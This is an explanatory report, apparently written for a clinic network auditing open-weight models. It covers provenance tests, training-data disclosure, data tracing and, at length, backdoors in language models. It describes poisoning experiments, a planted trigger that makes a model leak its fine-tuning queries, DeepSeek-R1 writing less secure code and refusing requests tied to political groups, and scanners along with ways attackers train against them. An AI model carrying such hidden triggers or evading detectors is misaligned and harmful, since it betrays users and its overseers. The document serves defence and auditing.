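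A model on a download page may be several steps removed from any well-known provider's release. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) gives the example of a Granite 3.1 model from IBM with 18 direct descendants on Hugging Face, five of them fine-tunes and 13 compressed copies. Other models are made by merging, which combines the weights of several models. Uploaders can name a model's parent on its page, but the field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

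The weights themselves are better evidence. Each layer of a model contains thousands of internal units in an arbitrary order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, does not change the model's output. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated orders, whereas fine-tuning leaves nearly every unit in its old position. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. They pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, and check whether the paired units occupy the same positions. For $h$ units, where $d_i$ is the difference in position within pair $i$, they compute

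$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}.$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart in the same position, and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. With 10,000 units, $r$ for unrelated models would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance, so even a modest correlation is very strong evidence of common ancestry.

Zhu and colleagues applied their tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the Llama 2 architecture, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these tests by shuffling the model's units. A second version realigns the units before comparing them and also works between different architectures, but it lacks the exact error probabilities of the first. Meta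 built the smaller Llama 3.2 3B using layers from Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues used the second version to work out which ones.

Merges leave a readable trace too. If a merged model is 70% model A and 30% model B, each of its weights is roughly

$$w_{\text{merged}} \approx 0.7\,w_A + 0.3\,w_B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{\text{merged}} - w_A \approx 0.3\,(w_B - w_A).$$

Anyone who has a merged model and its two parents can estimate the proportions in which the parents were mixed by sampling the models' weights. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for a merge with a published recipe and came within 0.011 of the true proportions. Their tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 7-billion-parameter model instead of the full 15 gigabytes and takes about two minutes on a laptop. For ordinary fine-tunes, it identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models in its test. The test was small, and the tool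 can identify only parents in its database of 37 base models.

A similarity score between two models is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics in Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. People argued about the score for days before anyone compared it with the range for unrelated models, which is roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The score looks suspicious against that range, but no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis.

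All these tests require the weights, so they would not have helped Cursor's customers, who could reach its model only over a network.

### What the weights reveal about the training data

A model's ancestry is weak evidence of what it was trained on. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if each began with its own random starting weights, even if both were trained on the same data. To find out whether a particular document was in the training data, an outsider can try membership inference, a statistical test based on the probabilities the model assigns to text. Training raises the probability of the training text, so an unusually high probability may mean that the document was in the data. It may also mean that the document is easy to predict, as a standard consent form would be. More elaborate tests are designed to correct for this, for instance by looking only at the least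 predictable words.

It is hard to tell whether a particular document was in a model's pretraining data, because each document is typically used only once or a few times, among trillions of other tokens. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) reviews the research, including a study that used passages from the Pile, a public training corpus. The study compared passages used in training with passages that the Pile's makers had held back, and existing tests often did little better than guessing which were which. Critics objected that the study had deliberately made the two groups as similar as possible, but a test must work under those conditions to show whether one particular document was used.

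Some earlier tests had looked far more successful, apparently because of how their designers chose the examples. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before a model's training as examples of text it was trained on, and later articles as examples of text it wasn't. Another group showed that, on benchmarks of this kind, a program that counts words can separate the two almost perfectly without using the model. Newer articles mention newer things, so the tests may have been detecting when an article was written rather than whether the model was trained on it.

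Al Sahili and colleagues also gave GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the first 50 tokens of each of 1,000 passages from its training data. They generated 20 continuations for each passage and used membership tests to pick the real one. Ranking the candidates by probability alone put the exact continuation first for up to 50.7% of the passages. The specialised tests improved on this only marginally, and some did worse. The model had clearly memorised a good deal, but the experimenters already knew that every passage came from the training data, and the network would not know that about its own documents.

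A weak test adds little information. Suppose the network thinks there is a 10% chance that a patient's public blog post was in the pretraining data, and it uses a test that flags 55% of training documents and 45% of others. A positive result would raise the estimate to only about 12%, and a negative one would lower it to about 8%. Some unusual or often repeated texts stand out clearly, so a very strong result can still be worth investigating. Fine-tuning data is different because the developer knows exactly which records it used and often trains on them several times.

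### Model cards and disclosure laws

The remaining source is the provider's own account, usually in a model card, the description published with a model. Model cards tend to be more informative about test scores than about data. Islam and Zaman's audit found few open-weight releases with a proper explanation of how the provider acquired its training text, though two laws now require more disclosure.

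California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The summary must give the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and collection dates. It must also state whether they include personal information or copyrighted material, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether it used synthetic (computer-generated) data. An organisation that substantially modifies a model, for instance by fine-tuning it, also counts as a developer if members of the public will use the result. The law does not count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a tool for the network's own doctors would probably be exempt.

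The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of the training content using a template from the European Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10% of domains by volume of scraped text. Small companies can provide a shorter list.

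Providers have responded in different ways. The team behind the Swiss model Apertus publishes the EU summary alongside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic posted short, general summaries for California. xAI sued the state days before the law took effect, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets.

Even full compliance would not answer the network's main question. Under the California law, the network can learn that a corpus contains personal information, but not whose. The EU list may name the large health websites a provider scraped, but a small patients' forum would probably fall below the cut-off.

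### The advisory on distillation

Some of the most disputed training data is text that other companies' models wrote. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. The technique is common and often legitimate, but OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies restrict it in their terms of use.

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling US companies' models on a large scale. The agencies say that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models through millions of requests, starting by late 2024. The companies allegedly sent requests through a grey market of resellers to get around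 regional restrictions. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

The accusation followed others made in April. Toner (2026), a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee that month that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. The White House made a similar charge, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

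Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had been public since January. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for later updates to V3, but the agencies do not say that. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence. These problems are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details, though they do not refute its general charge.

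A developer who has downloaded Qwen or Kimi cannot tell from the file whether the model was distilled from an American company's model, because distillation passes on behaviour through text without copying any weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested a method that recognised fine-tuned, compressed and merged descendants perfectly on their benchmarks but classed distilled models as unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir also say that tests of this kind cannot detect distillation. The best evidence is presumably in the American companies' request logs, which outsiders cannot see, or in the Chinese companies' training records. The EU template calls for providers to name the models that generated their synthetic data, so an honest summary would at least record the use of distillation.

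The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. If companies do this and the distillers don't notice, some open-weight models will be trained on deliberately degraded text. The clinic network could then be using a model with errors that were meant to hinder a competitor, and nothing in the documentation would explain those errors.

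### What fully open models add

With a fully open model, the network can search the training data instead of relying on a description of it. One of the two main current families is Ai2's Olmo. Olmo 3 comes in 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions, and Ai2 published its training data, code, logs and intermediate copies of the weights, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account by an Ai2 researcher. Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a more efficient design, in March 2026, and Olmo-core 3, new open software for training larger models, in October.

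ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS (2026) released version 1.5 of Apertus on 24 July 2026. It comes with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and Liip, a Swiss software company, notes that the smaller model runs comfortably on modern hardware. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the developers removed personal data before training and excluded websites that had opted out, including those that did so after their text was collected. A filter will miss some personal data in a corpus of this size, but outsiders can look for what it missed because the training data is published.

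More open models may be somewhat lower in quality. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus was downloaded more than four million times in its first year but still has weaknesses on key tasks. Those weaknesses may or may not matter for a job as narrow as drafting letters. The network could find out with little extra effort by adding Apertus 1.5 8B to its trial with 200 invented cases.

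The network still has to trust that the published corpus is the one the provider used. Releasing intermediate copies of the weights makes a false claim riskier for the provider, because someone with enough hardware could repeat part of the training and compare the results. Publishing the corpus also creates a privacy risk, because if the filter missed a patient's details, anyone can find them, not just auditors.

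### Tracing output with OLMoTrace

Investigating a corpus of several trillion tokens requires a good search tool. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Ai2 built for its own models. The tool compares a model's response with the model's entire training data, which for OLMo 2 32B means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Suppose such a model has drafted a letter of 458 tokens, the average response length in the paper's speed test. The tool then works as follows.

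1. It finds the passages in the letter that appear word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest possible match at each point. Matches cannot run across a full stop or a line break. To make this fast, Ai2 sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the remaining entries, so even 4.6 trillion of them would need only about 42 comparisons.
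2. It keeps the most distinctive passages. For each one, it multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Long passages with rare words get the lowest products, and the program keeps the lowest 5%, counted against the letter's length. For 458 tokens, that means 23 passages.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
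5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and the whole letter, and highlights the best matches most strongly.

The search takes about four and a half seconds. The network could search its own 40,000 letters (perhaps 32 million tokens) the same way to see whether the model's drafts copy sentences from them.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the output. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the program found at least ten documents with the same words. The model may have learned the fact from any or all of them, or from other pages that worded it differently. It would probably have written the same sentence if any one document had been missing. Proving cause would require retraining the model without the document and comparing the results, which is far too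 expensive. Liu and colleagues consider existing mathematical estimates of a document's influence impractical for trillions of tokens.

Many of the documents OLMoTrace retrieves are only loosely related to the response. When GPT-4o graded their relevance from 0 to 3, the top result scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. Exact matching also misses text that the model has reworded. In tests for *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did well on very short pieces of code but much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable split a match in two. Changing the name in a patient's story would split a match in the same way.

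*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study how OLMo 2 responds to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision itself. The simpler explanation for the decision's small share is that a decision takes only a few words, which leaves little text to match. It could also mean that the model does not copy its judgements from the training data.

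Tracing is therefore better for finding out whether a passage is in the corpus than for explaining why a model wrote something. Knowing whether the passage is there is often more important to a developer worried about inherited personal data. Searching the corpus for a patient's name and date of birth shows definitively whether that exact wording is present, which no membership test can do.

### Audit questions and the evidence they need

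Before choosing a model, a developer can decide which of these questions it must be able to answer.

| Audit question | Evidence needed | Which models supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the files the provider released? | The provider's signature, or a hash from its own website | Open-weight and fully open, if the provider publishes one |
| Can loading the model run someone else's code? | The file format and any scripts in the release | Open-weight and fully open |
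| Which earlier model does it descend from? | Its weights and those of the likely parents | Open-weight and fully open |
| What kinds of data did the provider use? | A model card or legally required summary | All three, often in general terms; fully open models also supply the data |
| Did it learn from another model's answers? | Training records, or the other company's request logs | Fully open; otherwise only the provider's word |
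| Is a particular record or passage in the pretraining data? | A searchable copy of the data | Fully open only |
| Did a particular document cause this output? | A second training run without the document | None in practice; possible in principle with a fully open model |

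## Testing for behaviour planted by someone else

A model can come from the right provider, in a safe file format, and still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger might be a rare phrase. The behaviour could be almost anything the attacker can train into the model, such as a letter that leaves out an allergy or a reply that repeats another patient's notes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as switching between two policies. For an input $x$ and a trigger $T$,

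$$p(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x)&\text{if } x \text{ contains } T\\ p^{b}(y\mid x)&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $p^{b}$ is the model's normal behaviour and $p^{t}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The same weights produce both, and nothing in the file marks where one ends and the other begins.

### How a backdoor gets in

The provider has the best opportunity to plant behaviour, because it controls all the training before release. It can add examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and outsiders won't see them unless it publishes its data. A single employee could do this without the company knowing.

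An honest provider can also pass on a backdoor that someone else planted. Much of the pretraining data comes from websites that anyone can edit, so an attacker can add harmful examples to it, which is called data poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus.

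Someone who re-uploads a modified model needs far fewer resources than a provider. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, by the security company ProjectDiscovery, describes a backdoor that the company planted in a 7-billion-parameter model in October 2026, using a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When the model ran inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. Abliterated models have been edited so that they no longer refuse requests, and people often download them without checking what else has changed.

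Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, hid a backdoor in a component that some new models use to look up stored values. They changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. With the trigger present, the model complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in one test set and 64.0% in another, compared with 0.9% and 0.0% without it. Checking a signature over every file would expose the change, but a check that left out this component would miss it.

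The remaining route for an attacker is the developer's own data supply. A contractor who cleans the clinic network's 40,000 letters could add malicious ones, and so could an employee or a company that sells synthetic examples. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning the web. One advantage for the network is that it can read its own training data.

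### Why ordinary tests miss it

Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 32,000. There are about 33 trillion possible three-token sequences. The network's 200 invented cases, at 4,000 tokens of doctor's notes each, contain about 800,000. If those sequences were random, the chance of including the trigger would be about one in 40 million. In practice the notes are written in ordinary medical language, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose a trigger that never appears in such notes.

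Safety training has the same problem. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tried several standard methods on models with planted backdoors, and the backdoors survived. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, one of these methods, training on inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour, made the backdoors harder to detect.

The trigger doesn't have to be a phrase. *You Are the Trigger*, a 2026 paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking, cites attacks that spread the trigger across a conversation in small pieces, and one in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. A developer who tested only the downloaded model would miss that last attack, because the behaviour would not exist until the model was fine-tuned.

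Ordinary tests sometimes reveal signs of planted behaviour. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for testers who have a model's weights but not its training data, found that some poisoned models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness and that their safety rules became easier to bypass in general. But an attacker can check for such side effects before releasing a model. In guidance summarised by Markovic, Microsoft and NVIDIA conclude that no amount of behavioural testing can establish what a model file is, and they advise companies to check its origin first.

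### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. One study assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of it. For a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens, the attacker would have to write 4.6 billion tokens of poisoned text, which is hardly practical. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data.

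The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

The poisoned documents were meant to teach models a simple behaviour, writing gibberish after the trigger. The team measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were too few to teach the behaviour.

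Those 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's, yet both models learned the backdoor about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

The pattern held in two further sets of experiments. In one, the team continued training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, so that a trigger switched its output from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model still refused harmful requests and performed normally on standard tests.

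The fine-tuning result is more worrying for the clinic network, because it suggests that adding thousands of good letters would not dilute a batch of bad ones. The figure of 250 comes from pretraining, though, and may not apply to fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues cite another group that needed only about 100 poisoned examples to make an older model treat a chosen phrase as negative.

These experiments are far from a working attack. Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to make a model omit allergies from otherwise normal letters. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the instruction and safety training that providers do before release, and they say that earlier evidence on this is inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study's models were also trained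 on little text for their size by current standards. For comparison, the training data of OLMo 2 32B contains more than 140 tokens per parameter.

### A base model prepared to leak fine-tuning data

Organisations that fine-tune on confidential records have a more specific reason to worry about backdoors. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied an attack in which a model's provider steals a developer's fine-tuning data. Before releasing the model, the provider trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. A developer then downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and deploys it. When the provider sends the secret instruction as an ordinary user, the model returns queries from the developer's data. The provider doesn't need the fine-tuned weights or access to the developer's servers.

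A query here means the input half of a training example. For the clinic network, the query is the doctor's notes, which may contain details the doctor deliberately left out of the letter.

The provider trains the model to respond to the instruction with text that resembles whatever queries it has learned. The model can therefore return the developer's queries, even though they did not exist when the provider planted the backdoor. Fine-tuning changes the queries but leaves the link between the instruction and the queries in place. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the words the model produced under the instruction with the words it had learned to predict in real queries. On a measure where zero means identical, the difference was 0.61 for a normal model and 0.11 for a backdoored one.

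#### The training setting that makes it possible

The fine-tuning formula given earlier rewards the model for predicting the letter $y$ from the notes $x$. Some training software also rewards it for predicting the notes:

$$\max_{\Phi}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi}(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

The first sum inside the brackets is the negative of the training loss on the queries. This loss trains the model to reproduce the exact wording of the notes, although the model will never have to write notes when in use. Zhang and colleagues found that several popular frameworks, among them version 0.15.1 of Hugging Face's TRL, include this loss by default, so a developer could easily train this way without choosing to.

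#### What the experiments recovered

The team played both roles, using four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. As the provider, they planted the backdoor using 5,000 general instructions and answers. As the developer, they fine-tuned these models on 5,000 examples from a different dataset, either Dolly, which contains general instructions, or Finance, which adds questions about money. Fewer than 0.3% of the developer's queries also appeared in the provider's data, so the models could not simply repeat what the provider had taught them.

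For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned models without the backdoor in the same way and gave them the same instruction. The scores below are for Dolly and measure how much of a real query the model reproduced, starting from the first word. A score of 100 means an exact copy. In this test, the attacker knew a word that some of the queries started with, and asked for ten answers.

| Model | Average score, unprepared | Average score, prepared | Best of ten, unprepared | Best of ten, prepared |
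|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.6 | 25.3 | 23.5 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 | 29.8 | 27.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 43.3 | 29.8 | 81.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.7 | 49.2 | 33.0 | 81.3 |

Models without the backdoor leaked too. In one comparison, a Qwen2.5 7B without the backdoor reproduced 9.1% of the queries word for word, while one with the backdoor reproduced 39.6%, roughly four times as many.

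The 76.3% figure comes from the most successful realistic test, in which the attacker had to guess how the queries began and recovered about 3,800 of the 5,000 exactly. People tend to start requests with the same few words, which makes guessing easier. The 50 most common openings in public datasets covered 88.5% of Dolly. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, recovery from Qwen2.5 32B reached 94.9%.

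Both results required a very large number of requests. The realistic tests used 2,000 answers per opening word and considered between 50 and 300 words, so the total could have reached 600,000. The 94.9% result used 200 answers for every training query, or a million in total. The clinic network writes only 20,000 letters a year, and only its own doctors can use its software. An outside provider would first have to get a login, and even 100,000 requests would stand out to anyone who looked at the logs. A company that offers a fine-tuned chatbot to the public doesn't have the protection of restricted access or low traffic.

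#### Defences that failed, and one that worked

Standard benchmarks did not expose the backdoor. Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.3% on a widely used knowledge test with or without it, and its score for following instructions improved with the backdoor. Neither LoRA nor compressing the weights to eight bits made much difference to the attack.

A developer could ask the model for its training queries and check whether it reproduces suspiciously many. This test worked when the provider's secret instruction was an ordinary sentence, because a differently worded request recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a model without the planted behaviour. But when the secret instruction was a meaningless string, the developer's request recovered only 6.2%, while the string itself recovered 35.9%. Longer training worsened the leak because the model memorised the queries more thoroughly. Differential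 privacy stopped the leak but reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 14.0% to 4.6% or less.

Training only on the responses, with the loss on the queries switched off, worked much better. The prepared Qwen2.5 7B's average score fell from 29.8 to 5.2 and its best-of-ten score from 63.5 to 14.3, both below the scores of the unprepared model trained the usual way. Zhang and colleagues present this as proof that the attack needs the loss on queries. They still conclude that simple defences cannot fully address the threat, which is too pessimistic for a developer who can switch that loss off.

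The result comes from one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues did not report how many queries the model still reproduced word for word. Response-only training also does not stop the model memorising the responses, which for the clinic network are letters that contain names and diagnoses too. A provider could presumably prepare a model to repeat responses instead. The network should switch the setting on because it removes the training on queries that this attack relies on, but the letters would still need separate protection.

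### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Researchers planted all the backdoors described so far, which shows that such attacks are possible but not that anyone has carried one out. The closest thing to evidence from a widely used model is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study of DeepSeek-R1 by the American security company CrowdStrike.

CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan. It ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of details, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It used the published weights directly, without any filter from DeepSeek's app. Another language model graded the code for security flaws.

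Without the added details, 19% of the programs had serious flaws. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about 8 percentage points as a relative increase of almost 50%. Mentions of Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code. In a separate test, the websites R1 built for a Uyghur group repeatedly had severe security flaws, such as an administration page that anyone could open. Its websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

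The Tibet figure alone is not very strong evidence. If each combination produced 250 programs, 68 were flawed compared with about 48, and chance could produce an increase that large in about two of 120 comparisons. Grading errors may also have contributed. The grader's verdicts matched a human's about 91% of the time on a sample of 85 programs, but CrowdStrike does not say whether errors were more common on politically sensitive prompts. The case for a real effect is stronger because the increase also appeared with several related terms, and was often clearer in a smaller model trained on R1's answers.

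CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. It suggests that the flaws were a side effect of political training. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and a model trained to do so might come to associate certain names with negative behaviour in general. Other researchers have found that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it behave badly elsewhere, which they call emergent misalignment.

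R1's refusals look more deliberate. It declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, whereas Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning and then refused. Since CrowdStrike had added no filter, the refusals must come from the weights.

A side effect explains the insecure code better than sabotage does. Nearly three-quarters of the programs for Tibet had no serious flaw, so as sabotage this would be very unreliable. But a saboteur might choose a weak effect to avoid being caught, and only DeepSeek's training records could settle the question. The study does not cover the models DeepSeek has released since. The bank in Taiwan or the control system in Tibet would get worse code whatever the cause, so a developer should test for such effects without waiting to learn why they occur.

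### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, can look for backdoors when neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour is known. It needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no further training. Its four-stage scan relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned examples especially well.

1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
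2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, places each one in front of ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the candidates by how closely the reaction resembles that of a backdoored model.

Candidate triggers are ranked by three signs. The first is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them. The second is less varied output, because the trigger steers the model toward the attacker's chosen response. The third is a large difference between the outputs with and without the candidate.

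The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger, because a fragment of it can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model the team tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. Fragments worked less often in other models.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose backdoor always produces the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It found a working trigger for most but not all of the six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, which includes the size the clinic network wants.

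Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still get all 13 right about 5% of the time. This uncertainty matters to a site that scans thousands of uploads, most of them presumably harmless, but it matters less to the network, which is scanning one or two models and can investigate an alarm or choose a different download.

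Missed backdoors are the greater problem for the network. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss some other kinds. The backdoor that Zhang and colleagues built returns different text every time, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that it is absent.

Triggers based on a topic are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to people obsessed with a fictional series, and reports that only one of 512 texts the model generated freely had anything to do with the backdoor. The test used short outputs and a single setting, so it checked the scanner's basic assumption rather than the complete program. It still suggests that the scanner's first stage would often find nothing to work with. A backdoor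 that responded to a particular diagnosis could be just as hard to find.

### Other ways to detect or remove a backdoor

Some methods examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) presents a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. Its top choice was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It still found 10 of 12 backdoors when the attacker tried to hide them by retraining the part of the model that the statistic uses. But when the attacker penalised high scores on the statistic during training, it found neither of the two backdoors tested, and both still worked perfectly. Attackers can train against any published detector, so a detector's success against attackers who don't know about it is weak evidence that it will work against those who do.

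Other methods monitor the model's internal activity while it runs, for example with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which probes detected that a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. Some of those probes were built without any knowledge of the trigger. But a probe can raise an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in service than for approving a download. The researchers also planted those backdoors themselves, and a backdoor trained differently might not produce the same signal.

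*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined the internal workings of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose triggers switch them from English to French or German. Researchers who knew the trigger could separate triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. The features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response, so blocking them may not stop the behaviour. This work helps to explain backdoors, but it relied on knowing the trigger, and a developer who already knew the trigger would not need to search for it.

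*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), from a Microsoft researcher, presents a scanner that combines evidence from weight changes, likely triggers, internal activity and the model's output. Combining them makes sense because each method misses different things, but an attacker who knows the combination can prepare for it.

A developer could also try to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) describes a method that plants additional, known backdoors in a suspect model. The unknown backdoor then tends to end up close to the known ones in the model's internal representations, and further training on normal answers disables them together. Afterwards, the original triggers worked 4.41% of the time on average. A developer who didn't know the triggers, as the researchers did, would have no direct way to tell whether the method had worked, and would have changed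 a model that may have been clean to begin with.

### Tests for the clinic network

The network should start with its own letters, because they are the only training data it can inspect completely. It can record who supplied each batch and who could edit it. It can also search for unusual strings that recur in letters from one source and hardly anywhere else. This search would catch a clumsy backdoor but miss one triggered by a common medical term.

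Before fine-tuning, the network should scan the downloaded model and confirm that its training software ignores the doctors' notes when it computes the loss. It should scan the model again afterwards, in case fine-tuning triggered planted behaviour. A recurring string found in the second scan may just be the clinic's letterhead, so someone has to compare it with the training letters before reporting it.

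CrowdStrike's method is also easy to adapt. The network could take its 200 invented cases, change one detail that should not affect the letter, such as the patient's nationality or religion, and compare the errors. For a good chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for Tibet, it would need about 400 letters for each version, or two drafts of every case. That is a lot for doctors to read, so the network might limit the test to the one or two details that worry it most. The test finds only the effects that someone thought to look for, but it works equally well for planted and accidental ones.

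## Measuring how much private data a fine-tuned model remembers

Even if the downloaded model is clean and nobody has tampered with the letters, fine-tuning may cause the model to reveal a real patient's details to someone who has no right to see them. The clinic network can measure this risk before anyone uses the model, but the result depends heavily on what it measures and how.

### How a detail becomes recoverable

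Suppose a letter contains a seven-digit phone number and the model writes one digit at a time. Before training, each correct digit has a probability of about one in ten, so the model would write the whole number about once in ten million attempts. Training on the letter raises those probabilities. At just over 50% per digit, the model would write the number about once in 128 attempts, and at 90% per digit, it would do so in almost half of its attempts. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, would produce the number every time if each correct digit had a probability of just over 50%.

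These probabilities apply only when the model is given the right preceding text, which someone who wants the number usually has to know or guess.

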